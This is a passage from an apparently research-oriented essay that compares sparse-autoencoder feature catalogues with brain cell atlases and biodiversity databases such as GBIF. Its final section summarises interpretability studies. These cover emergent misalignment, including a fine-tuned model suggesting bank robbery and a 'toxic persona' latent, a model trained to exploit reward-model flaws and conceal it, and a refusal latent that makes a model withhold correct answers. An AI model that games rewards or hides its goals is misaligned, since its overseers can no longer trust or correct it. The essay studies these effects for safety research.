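Siletti and colleagues published the human counterpart in 2023. It has 31 superclusters, 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, according to the Allen Institute's *Human brain taxonomy of cell types*. It is based on more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brain, but from only three donors, according to the institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*. Three people are too few to show how much cell types vary between individuals.

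The successor to the mouse programme, the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network (BICAN), began with the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help to control movement. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026) reports 17.4 million cells across its studies, 92% of them human and the rest from macaques and marmosets. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026) reports that the atlas appeared in November in a package of 28 papers, with 61 cell groups based on 1.8 million nuclei. A day later, Europa Press' *Un mapa de 25 millones de células cerebrales* (2026) reported 25 million cells. These totals probably cover different sets of studies, so the size of a cell atlas can be ambiguous, as it can for a dictionary suite.

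BICAN needed a coordinate frame for each species. The human frame uses an average of brain scans from 1,071 people, and the macaque and marmoset frames each use an average of 25 animals. Each frame consists of an average image, a system of coordinates, the borders of the brain regions and the regions' names. Only the names are the same across species, so a researcher can use the name, but not the coordinates, of a marmoset's caudate nucleus to find the same region in a human.

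### Testing the clusters

A clustering program will produce clusters even if the differences between them mean little. Neuroscientists therefore look for evidence that the program didn't use.

Location is one such kind of evidence. Yao and colleagues found that every subclass had its own pattern of locations, and that a cell's position was a good guide to its class and subclass. The clustering program used only RNA data, so this agreement strongly supports the broader groups. The support isn't completely independent, because the researchers also considered locations when they finalised the atlas.

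Clusters should also recur in different animals. The median cluster contained cells from 14 mice, and only 23 clusters had cells from fewer than four. In another test, a program trained on part of the data assigned the remaining cells to groups, with a median accuracy of 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. This shows that the groups are distinguishable, but not that another team would have divided the cells in the same way.

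Atlases from other laboratories provide some evidence on whether the Allen Institute's results can be reproduced. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023) used 4.4 million nuclei from 55 mice and a different clustering program. Its clusters largely matched published ones for the motor cortex. *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presented a second spatial atlas, which largely agreed with the Allen Institute's on where the subclasses lie. However, the two spatial studies shared several authors and both relied on the Allen Institute's clusters, so their agreement doesn't test those clusters.

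Patch-seq measures electrical behaviour and shape as well as RNA in the same cell. A researcher attaches a fine glass pipette to a living cell, records its electrical activity, then draws out some of its contents to sequence the RNA. The researcher can also reconstruct the cell's shape. BICAN used Patch-seq on macaque medium spiny neurons, a major type of nerve cell in the basal ganglia. Shape and electrical behaviour differed between RNA subclasses, but also varied in ways that didn't match the subclasses. Patch-seq requires living tissue, so it can't easily check millions of cells.

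Researchers can also define cell types by how cells connect, without any RNA data. The FlyWire project has mapped 139,255 nerve cells in the brain of one adult fruit fly, with more than 50 million connections. Software traced the cells through microscope images and people corrected its mistakes. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024) sorted the cells into 8,453 types, of which 3,643 came from the hemibrain, an earlier map of part of another fly's brain.

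The researchers could match nearly all the hemibrain's cells, but they couldn't reliably find about a third of its proposed types in the second fly. They therefore suggested defining a type as a group of cells that match cells in another brain more closely than they match the remaining cells in their own. Under this definition, a group found in only one brain doesn't count as a type.

The fly catalogue has continued to change. Reiser Lab's *Female Adult Fly Brain* listed 8,806 types in October 2025, and FlyWire Codex's *What's New?* records the addition of a male fly's nervous system and a page of cell types covering all the datasets. Types can be useful before the list is complete. *Neuronal “parts list” and wiring diagram for a visual system* notes that rules about which types connect to which had already proved essential for understanding fly vision.

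MICrONS, a project on the mouse visual cortex, combined a map of the connections between nerve cells with recordings of their activity. Eyewire's *The MICrONS Explorer* describes how researchers recorded the cells while a mouse watched images and films. They then cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into more than 27,000 slices and reconstructed 200,000 cells with about 500 million connections. Researchers can use the data to study whether cells with similar wiring respond to similar things. But the data come from one mouse, so they can't show whether a group of cells recurs in other animals, and they don't fully include long-distance connections.

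### Types or cuts in a continuum?

Neuroscientists disagree about how many of these clusters are separate types. *The Human Cell Atlas*, a 2017 plan for cataloguing all human cells, predicted that broad distinctions would be easy to agree on but said that finer ones might be gradual. It also said it was unclear whether classifying cells by shape, molecules and physiology would produce the same types.

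A made-up example shows how a rule can create types from gradual variation. Suppose 100 cells lie in a row. Gene 1 is active in the first 5 cells, gene 2 in the first 10, and so on up to gene 20, which is active in all 100. The row has no natural border. But if a program cuts it in the middle, exactly eight genes meet the two conditions given above (with the 50% minimum), so the halves count as two clusters. Under a rule that required only three such genes, the row could have five clusters of 20 cells each.

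The two mouse atlases of 2023 used different rules. The Allen Institute's program required eight genes, while the other atlas required at least three discrete markers. The definitions of a marker may also differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, and neither rule is obviously right.

*Cell types as species* (2022) points out that dividing continuous variation can involve subjective decisions, and calls clustering "more an art than a science". *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (2020) describes some types, such as the chandelier cells of the cortex, as clearly distinct, but says other cells differ by temporary state or vary gradually from place to place. It therefore recommends defining types hierarchically and by probability, so that a cell could have a 70% probability of belonging to one type and a 30% probability of belonging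 to another.

Temporary states and age also affect a cell's profile, which complicates classification. In the BICAN studies, RNA from any cell type in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, was enough to predict a person's age to within about five years. Yao and colleagues tested one such influence by collecting some cells during the mice's dark phase, and found that it hardly affected the classification. They still warn that some clusters may not be true cell types. The evidence supports this caution, since the independent tests are much stronger for classes and subclasses than for the 5,322 clusters.

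### Provisional names and versions

The clusters may change, so the field names them without treating them as final. *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain* (2020) defines a taxonomy as the output of one algorithm on one dataset, and calls its clusters "provisional cell types". Each taxonomy has an identifier, and the human taxonomy's is CCN202210140, version 1.0.0.

A separate vocabulary, the Cell Ontology, holds types that experts have accepted. In 2017, *Cell type discovery and representation* suggested that the ontology's curators consider requiring independent validation for new types and keeping them on a provisional list until they were validated. BICAN is now adding its types to the ontology, with the evidence for them.

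BICAN also has a standard file format for taxonomies, described in *A layered standards framework for integrating single-cell and spatial omics data* (Ray, Miller and colleagues, 2026). A file can contain the data, the hierarchy, the names and the evidence for each type. More than a dozen taxonomies from 2016 to 2025 are available in this format. Outside researchers can use a website to propose splitting or merging types, and the Allen Institute's *MapMyCells* to label their own cells with names from a reference taxonomy.

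The system does not yet record how types split, merge or overlap between versions, and Ray and colleagues say future models need to do so. Without such a record, a researcher may not know what happened to a type named in an older paper.

### Applying the procedure to networks

Interpretability researchers have compared their own work to cell biology. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues compare their claims about features to the cell theory Theodor Schwann proposed in 1839, and note that one of Schwann's three claims was wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compare features to cells as basic building blocks, but caution against taking this too literally because features, unlike cells, are not yet well defined.

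This objection is serious because a membrane separates a cell from its neighbours whether or not anyone classifies it, whereas a latent exists only because someone trained a dictionary. It is therefore unclear what to count instead of cells in a census of a network.

One possible counterpart to the cell is the activation vector. Clustering these vectors produces something like the Activation Atlas. But biologists usually assign a cell to one type, whereas an activation vector can contain many features at once, so putting it in a single cluster loses information.

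Treating each latent as a cell and each dictionary as a brain works better. A type is then a group of latents that recurs across training runs, and the definition from the fly studies applies directly. For example, a bridge latent would meet the definition if it had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a latent from another run and at most 0.4 with any other latent in its own dictionary. If two San Francisco latents had a similarity of 0.8 with each other but at most 0.6 with any latent in the other run, they would fail as separate types, and the cataloguer should consider merging them.

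A fixed threshold of 0.7, as in the comparisons between seeds, doesn't account for close neighbours within a dictionary. The fly rule does, but it could reject good latents in crowded regions, where Lim and colleagues found that latents recurred most often. The rule would need testing before anyone adopted it.

The rest of the procedure also has counterparts, some of them incomplete:

| Part of a cell atlas | Counterpart in a network | What exists |
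|---|---|---|
| Expression profiles | Activation vectors | Complete recordings for open models |
| Clusters | Latents, or groups of matching latents | Many dictionaries, but no agreed rule for grouping latents |
| Hierarchy | Broad and narrow latents | Partial, as in Matryoshka dictionaries |
| Common coordinates | Layer and neuron numbers | Shared by copies of a model, but not by separately trained models |
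| Independent measurements | Effects on the output, connections | Available, but not a standard test for entries |
| Provisional names | Neuronpedia addresses | Names for latents, but not for features that recur |
| Open data | Downloadable weights, Neuronpedia exports | Widely available |

Yao and colleagues found that the number of clusters in a brain region didn't depend on how many cells they had sampled there. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters, although the team had profiled far more cells from the cortex and related areas. This suggests that the differences in cluster numbers reflect the brain regions and not just the sampling. The number of latents in a dictionary can't provide similar evidence, because researchers choose it before training.

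A hierarchy may also mean less for network features than for cell types. Yao and colleagues justify their cell-type hierarchy partly by evolution, since cell types, like species, descend from earlier ones. Features have no comparable ancestry, so a tree of features might only be a convenient way to organize them.

#### Coordinates, second measurements and names

Layer and neuron numbers specify a location exactly, but neuron 447 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 447 in a separately trained network, which may not even have the same number of layers. BICAN's frames suggest that catalogues could partly solve this by sharing names for places without sharing coordinates. Catalogues could describe a latent's location by its site and relative depth, such as "residual stream, 50%". They could also record every latent's activity on the same public set of texts, so that people could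 compare latents from different models by when they are active.

A second, independent measurement would strengthen individual entries most. The examples, the histogram and usually the label on a feature page all come from the same activations, so their agreement is weak evidence. A network version of Patch-seq would also measure which other latents feed into each latent and how switching it off changes the output. If latents with similar examples also had similar effects and connections, that would support grouping them. Output-based labels and attribution graphs already supply some of these data, but the large suites don't use them to decide which latents to accept, merge or discard.

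Names would be easier to improve. A Neuronpedia address already serves as a provisional identifier. Catalogues still need a second list, limited to features that have passed agreed tests, with the evidence for each feature and the latents that belong to it. Researchers could then cite a tested feature for plural nouns instead of choosing among the 101 latents with that label.

### Where networks are easier to study, and where they aren't

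Everyone who downloads Gemma 2 2B gets the same network, but no two mice have identical brains. The 7 million profiles in the mouse atlas came from 317 animals and are equal to only about 5% of the number of cells in a single mouse brain. Sequencing also destroys each cell, so nobody can measure it again under different conditions.

Some brain cells are lost before they can be sequenced. Yao and colleagues think that separating the tissue damaged large nerve cells most often, which probably left their atlas incomplete in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. They filled some of the gaps with 1,687 nuclei collected by another method. Researchers studying an open neural network don't have this problem, because they can record every unit on any text, as often as they like.

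Latents are also much easier to intervene on than brain cells. Switching off a latent takes a few lines of code. To target one type of brain cell, biologists may need a virus carrying a stretch of DNA that is active only in that type. A public collection now has more than 400 such stretches for cell types of the basal ganglia, and researchers had to find and test them one by one.

But the equivalent of a second mouse is a second network trained from a new random start, not an exact copy of the first. A cluster that appears in 14 mice is evidence about mice in general, while two laboratories that get the same activations from the same copy of Gemma have only shown that their software gives the same results. The seed experiments test more than this because they train new dictionaries, but they still describe one network. Training a second network is affordable for small models but extremely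 expensive for the largest ones.

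## What biodiversity databases show about collecting and naming

Biodiversity databases pool records that museums, agencies and amateurs made for their own purposes, under names that keep changing. Brain atlases, by contrast, come from a few large projects that decide in advance what to measure. Feature catalogues increasingly resemble biodiversity databases, since sites such as Neuronpedia collect dictionaries that many groups trained for different reasons.

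### How GBIF works

The largest of these databases is the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which member states of the OECD launched about 25 years ago. Its basic unit is the occurrence record, which reports that a species was detected at a certain place and time. The source may be a museum label, a birdwatcher's list, a camera trap or DNA in a water sample. On 1 April 2026 GBIF gave access to 3.66 billion records in 121,395 datasets from 2,669 publishers (Figueira 2026, *GBIF Global Biodiversity Information Facility*). By October 2025, 14,415 peer-reviewed papers had used the data.

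Institutions publish their records in a common format called Darwin Core, so that a date or a pair of coordinates means the same thing in every dataset. GBIF then matches the species names to a reference taxonomy. *Big Week In Biodiversity Informatics* (Du Clos, 2026) reports that GBIF switched this taxonomy in June 2026 from its own list to the Catalogue of Life. The Catalogue of Life (2025) has a base release, which taxonomic experts have verified, and an extended release, which GBIF uses.

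The change gave every species a new identifier. The identifier for the damselfly *Calopteryx splendens*, for example, changed from 1427067 to Q2M4. According to GBIF's guide to the change, links to old species pages redirect to the new ones, but an old link to a record search finds nothing unless the user adds a code for the old taxonomy. GBIF classifies every record under both taxonomies and publishes a file that maps old identifiers to new ones. Anyone who retrains a dictionary on the same network could publish a similar file, listing the closest new latents for each old one and marking those that have no match.

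Each download gets a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent reference to the data as it was on that date. A researcher who filters or combines downloads can register the result as a "derived dataset" with its own DOI. On its *Derived dataset* page, GBIF asks for a list of the source datasets, ideally with the number of records from each, so that the original publishers get credit.

GBIF's users agree to cite a DOI, but only a "narrow majority" do, according to its *Data use* page. Staff therefore also look for papers that mention GBIF and check them by hand. This work found more than six papers a day in 2024, according to *Globally aggregated biodiversity data impact predictive and descriptive research* (Steinke, Gemeinholzer and colleagues, 2025). A commenter on GBIF's blog post *Search, download, analyze and cite (repeat if necessary)* objects that a dataset's DOI doesn't show whether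 researchers used the publisher's original data or GBIF's interpretation of them. Activations have the same problem, because different software can produce different values for the same latent and text.

### What a type specimen does

Zoologists attach the name of a species to a physical specimen, called the type, which settles which animals keep the name when opinions about the species change. The type doesn't have to be typical of the species. If zoologists split a species in two, the part that includes the type keeps the name, and the other part normally takes the oldest available name whose own type belongs to it. If they merge two species, the combined species normally takes the older name.

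The common pipistrelle, probably Europe's most abundant bat, shows how this works and how it can fail. Schreber named it in 1774, and for most of the 20th century zoologists treated it as one species. In 1993 Jones and van Parijs found that it made two kinds of echolocation call, with average frequencies of about 46 and 55 kilohertz, and that all the bats in a colony made the same kind. In *Vespertilio pipistrellus Schreber, 1774 and V. pygmaeus Leach, 1825*, Jones and Barratt (1999) list later evidence that bats with the two kinds of call had separate mating groups and different diets, and differed by 11% in a stretch of mitochondrial DNA.

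The old types couldn't show which kind should keep the name *pipistrellus*. Nobody knew of a surviving specimen from Schreber's description. An old name, *pygmaeus*, was available for the other kind. Leach had given it in 1825 to a small bat from Dartmoor, which later zoologists had dismissed as a young common pipistrelle. Leach's only specimen was still in London, but it was an infant. Jones reported in a 2000 comment, printed after one by Hutson (2000), that he and his colleagues had been unable to extract DNA from it.

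Jones and Barratt asked the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature to set aside the old types and appoint replacements, called neotypes. They proposed a male from Beauvais Cathedral in France for the lower-pitched species and a female from a lake near Bath for the higher-pitched one, both with DNA data. They conceded that giving the old name to the lower-pitched bats was "perhaps somewhat arbitrary", although Schreber's picture looked more like those bats.

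Some zoologists preferred to call the higher-pitched species *mediterraneus*, a name from 1904. Supporters of *pygmaeus* replied that at least 15 other names were older than *mediterraneus*, so the name might have to change again if any of them turned out to belong to the same bat. Meanwhile, as Hutson noted, authors in different countries had begun to use both *mediterraneus* and *pygmaeus*. *Opinion 2028 (Case 3073)* (2003) records that the Commission chose *pygmaeus* by 24 votes to 1. The vote closed more than five years after the application arrived.

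### Old records under a split name

The ruling settled the names, but not which species people had seen before the split. In *Problems with Pipistrelle bat designations on NBN Atlas*, a forum thread that Mark Pollitt started, a British recorder explains the usual solution. Recorders enter old sightings under *Pipistrellus pipistrellus* "sensu lato" (in the broad sense), and use "sensu stricto" for newer ones where the observer has told the two species apart. Software can lose this distinction. Pollitt had noticed that both entries for the bat on one list of protected species led to the combined group, so the species itself was missing.

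Location can sometimes show which species an old record refers to. Godlevska and Gazaryan (2024), in *Near or far*, found that in Eastern Europe and the Caucasus the lower-pitched species lives only in the south, a much smaller range than zoologists had assumed. They therefore reassigned all the old records from areas with only the higher-pitched species to that species.

Bird databases routinely revise old records when species are split or merged. In 2025 eBird (2025), which collects birdwatchers' sightings, gained 40 species from splits and lost 18 through mergers. The site reviews all its observations at each yearly revision, and in 2023 there were 1.5 billion of them, according to eBird's *2023 taxonomy update* (2023). One of the 2025 splits divided the warbling vireo into an eastern and a western species. Birds Canada's *NatureCounts Taxonomy Update 2025* (2025) notes that the Rocky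 Mountains roughly separate the two in Canada, so a record's coordinates usually indicate which new name applies.

Counting similar species together can conceal trends in each. *Do We Need to Use Bats as Bioindicators?* gives the example of two *Myotis* bats that the UK's biodiversity index combines because they are hard to tell apart in the field. An increase in one could hide a decline in the other.

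A claim about the single San Francisco latent in Claude's smallest dictionary is likewise a claim in the broad sense, now that a larger dictionary has eleven San Francisco latents. But a claim about a network is easier to recheck than one about a bat. If the researchers kept the original texts, anyone with access to the model can run them again and see which of the eleven latents are active.

### A type specimen for a feature

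A type for a feature could consist of one latent's weights, the exact version of the model, and a fixed set of texts with the latent's activation on every token. A text could not be the type by itself, because it activates many latents. The weights alone would not be enough either, because they are of little use for comparing latents from different models, whose activation spaces have different axes.

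A naming rule would also have to say what happens when weights and texts disagree. In a made-up case, the type is a bridge latent that is active on 20 of 100 fixed texts. A new dictionary has no exact match, but it has these two candidates:

| Candidate | Cosine similarity to the type | Active on how many of the 20 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.9 | 4 |
| Latent B | 0.5 | 18 |

Such conflicts are possible, since Suvorikova and colleagues proved that comparing latents by direction and by activity can give completely different results. Latent A might be the old bridge latent after absorption, with narrower latents now active in its place on the other 16 texts. Activity is probably the better basis for a name, because most labels describe the texts that activate a latent, and because activity can also be compared between models. But a researcher who wants to steer the model would care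 more about direction, so the catalogue should record both.

The case of Leach's infant bat shows that the texts need to be chosen carefully. If every text in the set mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, the set can't show whether the name should go to a later latent for bridges or to one for the city. A good set would include other bridges, other parts of the city, weak activations and near misses. Some sets would still prove inadequate, so the field would need a procedure for replacing them and someone with the authority to decide.

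### Where people look

GBIF's records depend on where people look as well as on where species live. *A Global, Taxon-Stratified, High-Resolution Sampling-Effort Dataset From GBIF* (El-Gabbas, 2026) maps about 2.84 billion records from 1980 onwards. On a grid of roughly one-kilometre squares, 95% of the records come from 0.93% of the world's land, and 95% of the land has no records. Observers tend to stay near roads, cities and research institutions. Most records come from places such as Western Europe and the United States. On coarser maps, national borders show because some countries share much more data than others.

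People also prefer some species to others. Birds account for 77% of the records, with about 195,000 per species, while insects have about 760 per species. *Taxonomic description curves of major lineages* found that the rate of naming new species rises and falls at the same time in different groups, which probably reflects historical events.

These biases are large enough to reverse a conclusion. Far more species live in the Amazon basin than in Western Europe, but few people have recorded them, so El-Gabbas's map shows the highest number of recorded species in Western Europe.

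Ecologists have several corrections. They can thin out dense clusters of records, or include the amount of observation as a variable in their models. They can also use records of similar species to estimate where people looked, a method called target-group background. Here is a made-up example for a woodpecker, in a district where half the land is near roads:

| Area | Records of all birds | Records of the woodpecker | Woodpecker's share |
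|---|---|---|---|
| Near roads | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Far from roads | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The woodpecker makes up the same share of all bird records near roads as away from them. Its raw count is nine times as high near roads because birdwatchers record more birds there. Comparing shares assumes that people record the woodpecker about as readily as other birds, and it doesn't work where nobody has looked.

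The same table could describe a feature page. If a collection has 900 English texts and 100 Serbian ones, and a bridge latent is active on a tenth of each, 90% of its activating texts will be in English. A reader might conclude that the latent responds to English writing about bridges. Dividing by the number of texts in each language would prevent this mistake, but the page's makers can only do this if they have recorded what the collection contains.

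El-Gabbas also warns that a zero on the map means that GBIF has no record, not that the species is absent. Similarly, a latent that looks dead on its feature page may be active on other text.

The choice of models is also uneven, since most of those on Neuronpedia are versions of Gemma or Qwen. Steinke and colleagues found that biological research follows the supply of data, with papers tending to study the groups that are abundant in GBIF, such as vertebrates and flowering plants and their relatives. Feature catalogues probably influence research in a similar way. Their bias is harder to measure, though, because El-Gabbas could divide by the Earth's area, and there is no comparable total for the texts a model might read.

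### Findings that no contributor planned

Researchers can use pooled records to answer questions that the people who made them never asked. Researchers who ringed bats in Eastern Europe before the pipistrelle was split into two species thought they were studying one, so they could not have planned to compare the two. Godlevska and Gazaryan later assigned the long-distance flights of those bats to the higher-pitched species. They combined this with breeding-season records, in which females outnumbered males in Eastern Europe and males outnumbered females in the Caucasus. Together with late autumn records from the Caucasus, this suggests that the higher-pitched species migrates there for the winter and that the lower-pitched one stays where it is.

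Other uses are even further from the original purpose. GBIF's *Data use* page features a 2025 paper by Barroso and colleagues, which concluded that climate change increases the health risk from scorpion stings in Brazil. GBIF's *Science Review* highlights 12 studies of human health, including work on mpox and on mercury poisoning from illegal gold mining. Steinke and colleagues report that an intergovernmental assessment of invasive species cited 130 papers that used GBIF's data, and that these papers supported 31 of the assessment's 32 background messages.

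This kind of reuse depends on keeping the underlying observations. A list of species names for each country would not have been enough to work out where the bats migrate. For the same reason, feature catalogues should keep texts and activations as well as labels.

### Where the comparison fails

Members of a species share ancestors, so zoologists have a reason to expect calls, diet and DNA to point to the same groups. Latents have no common descent, so there is less reason to expect a latent's direction, activating texts and effects on the output to agree.

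Species also exist independently of the tools used to find them. The higher-pitched pipistrelles had their own calls and mating groups before anyone recorded them with an ultrasound detector. Zoologists argue about where one species ends and another begins, but they agree that the bats existed before the detector. Latents, by contrast, come from trained dictionaries, and researchers such as Peng and Leask disagree about whether a fixed list of features underlies them.

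A type specimen would not resolve this disagreement, because it fixes what a name refers to but doesn't show that the group is real. *Pygmaeus* had a type specimen in London for more than a century while zoologists thought no such species existed.

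## What researchers have done with feature catalogues

Templeton and colleagues hoped that researchers could build a dictionary once and then consult it for each new problem, much as biologists consult GBIF. In studies from 2025 and 2026, some researchers did use an existing catalogue, while others trained a new dictionary for their own problem.

### The toxic persona

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on wrong answers to thousands of questions in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When they asked the copy trained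 on wrong car-maintenance answers for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer and compared each latent's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each one. From these they selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while making no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The team worked out what the ten responded to only after selecting them. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" latent. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o malicious, and lowering it made the misaligned copies behave better.

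These results suggest that bad advice strengthens a character the model had already learned from its original training text. Another OpenAI model's written reasoning supports this interpretation. It sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" after the model had been rewarded for wrong answers in training.

The researchers got the idea of a toxic persona from the dictionary, without having to think of it in advance. But feature pages would have added little to the search, because the researchers chose features almost entirely by their activity and the effects of steering. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment on GPT-4o, because its weights are private.

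### Checking the claim with public dictionaries

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used four open models and dictionaries released by others, including some from both Gemma Scope suites. They trained one version of each model on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers in the same field, so that comparing the two would cancel out changes due to the subject matter. A latent with an average activity of 0.2 in the good version and 0.9 in the harmful one would have shifted by 0.7.

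For each field, the researchers listed the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases. They took labels from Neuronpedia where it had them and had a language model write the rest. Most of the latents had nothing to do with misalignment, so they used the labels to choose about 30 per model, on subjects such as jailbreaks, manipulation, mockery and refusal.

A fifth of these latents made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest was latent 16410 in a Gemma 3 27B dictionary, which responds to attempts to talk the model into an "uncensored" mode. Raising it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

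Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 latents chosen at random from the same lists. For each group of latents, the table shows the average of the highest misalignment rate each latent reached without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

| Model | Latents chosen by label | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

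The size of a latent's shift didn't predict how well it worked for steering, so the labels supplied information that the activity measurements lacked. This is good evidence that a catalogue's labels can be useful, even though four fifths of the chosen latents failed. The comparison doesn't include Gemma 3, the model with the most striking result.

Using a different selection method, Arditi and Chen had already found three of the four Llama latents that worked. But both groups used the same Llama dictionary, so the overlap doesn't show that a newly trained dictionary would contain those latents.

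The researchers then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the harmful latents, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. So the texts that activate a latent don't always strengthen it when a model is trained on them.

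### Comparing models

Both persona studies compare two versions of one model. A dictionary is easy to use for this because the same latents can describe both versions. Comparing versions also narrows the search. In the experiments on open models, the activity of only 7% to 27% of latents changed at all, depending on the model and layer.

Separately trained models don't share axes, but researchers can compare the texts the models write. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a 2025 study in which Tjuatja and Neubig used latents as a checklist of properties a text might have. Tjuatja and Neubig found that the 13-billion-parameter version of the model OLMo 2 was better than the 7-billion-parameter version at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", in historical texts, a difference few people would have thought to test for.

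### Parts for tracing a refusal

In November 2025 Anthropic reported preliminary work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds information. The model correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-option quiz. When each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

The researchers traced the drop in accuracy through the model's attention heads, using latents from a crosscoder that colleagues had trained for an earlier study. Latents that detected harm interacted with a refusal latent, and together they reduced certain heads' attention to the correct option. Lowering the refusal latent alone brought accuracy back to 93%.

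The result shows that the latent affects the answer, though it may also do so by routes other than the one the researchers traced. This is close to what Templeton and colleagues had in mind, because the researchers used latents from an old dictionary to study a new problem. As with GPT-4o, though, outsiders can't repeat the work.

### An auditing game

A harder test is to find something that a model's makers have hidden in it. For an auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

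Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an auditing agent, another Claude model that could question it and use tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models.

The agent did no better with an SAE in any of the set-ups the researchers tried. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but apparently none for the idea connecting those habits. They had trained the SAE on general text, without the synthetic documents. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the synthetic documents.

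This is a serious problem for prepared catalogues, because an auditor usually doesn't know what is hidden and so can't make sure that the dictionary's training text includes it. If the auditor can get the model's own training data, searching it directly may be enough. Agents that could search only the early training text, which included the synthetic documents, often found the Oxford study almost immediately.

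### Butterflies and headlines

Dictionaries can also help people study things other than AI. Peng and colleagues describe work by Movva and colleagues, who trained an SAE on vectors representing the meaning of news headlines. They selected the latents that best predicted how much attention a headline got, and turned each latent's label into a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful.

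Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, did something similar with pictures of *Heliconius* butterflies. Some species of this group have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists tell them apart by small details of the wings. The researchers ran about 24,800 photographs through DINOv3 and trained SAEs on the activations. They then ranked the latents by how well each one separated two lookalike subspecies:

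selectivity = 2 × |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of photographs of each subspecies. U/(n₁n₂) is the share of pairs, with one photograph from each subspecies, in which the photograph of the first subspecies activates the latent more strongly. A share of 95% gives a selectivity of 0.9. The selectivity is 0 when the share is 50%, which means the latent is useless for telling the two subspecies apart.

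A butterfly expert on the team looked at the top five latents for each of three lookalike pairs. Depending on the pair, 60% to 100% of them matched traits that biologists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing. One of these latents also exposed a labelling error in the collection, because the photograph labelled *H. melpomene* that ranked highest on it actually showed *H. erato*.

Beattie and colleagues describe this as rediscovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work. They also tested the method on fish and found that body parts covering little of the image were much harder to recover than common ones, so a catalogue made this way could miss the inconspicuous traits that biologists haven't noticed yet.

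Both projects trained new dictionaries on their own material. Of these studies, only the one by Vetter and colleagues relied on public dictionaries and their published labels.

### Where simpler methods won

In two large tests in 2025, SAEs did worse than simpler methods. One was AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that covers 500 concepts. For each concept, they generated texts with and without it and tested how well various methods could tell the two apart, mostly using the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods did better than the SAE, including asking a language model whether the concept was present.

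AxBench also tested steering. A method had to make the model answer a question such as "where should I visit today?" while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Raising the latent that best predicted the concept worked less well than either fine-tuning the model or asking it to mention the concept.

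The other test used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Some probes used the ordinary activations of Gemma 2 9B, and others used the latents of an SAE for the same model. The latents gave no advantage, even when there were few training examples, one answer was much more common than the other, or some examples had the wrong label.

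This is to be expected, because an SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks, and they usually lose some. A probe on latents could still outperform one on the activation vector if the latents made the information easier to use, especially with little training data. The failure with few examples is therefore the most damaging part of the result.

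According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to this research by giving SAEs a lower priority. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues described a wider change in the team's direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, with measurable progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports the change with an example from Anthropic, where simple steering had proved more effective than complex methods in work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested.

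The team kept working on dictionaries, though, and released the Gemma Scope 2 suite later that month. McDougall and Conmy, the first two authors on its paper, had both signed the statement.

### Discovering and acting

Kenny Peng and colleagues argue that these failures and the successes involve different kinds of task. In AxBench and the probing study, the researchers named a concept and the method had to detect it or make the model use it. Many methods do this well. In the headline study, nobody knew in advance which concept to look for, and a dictionary offered a long but manageable list of candidates.

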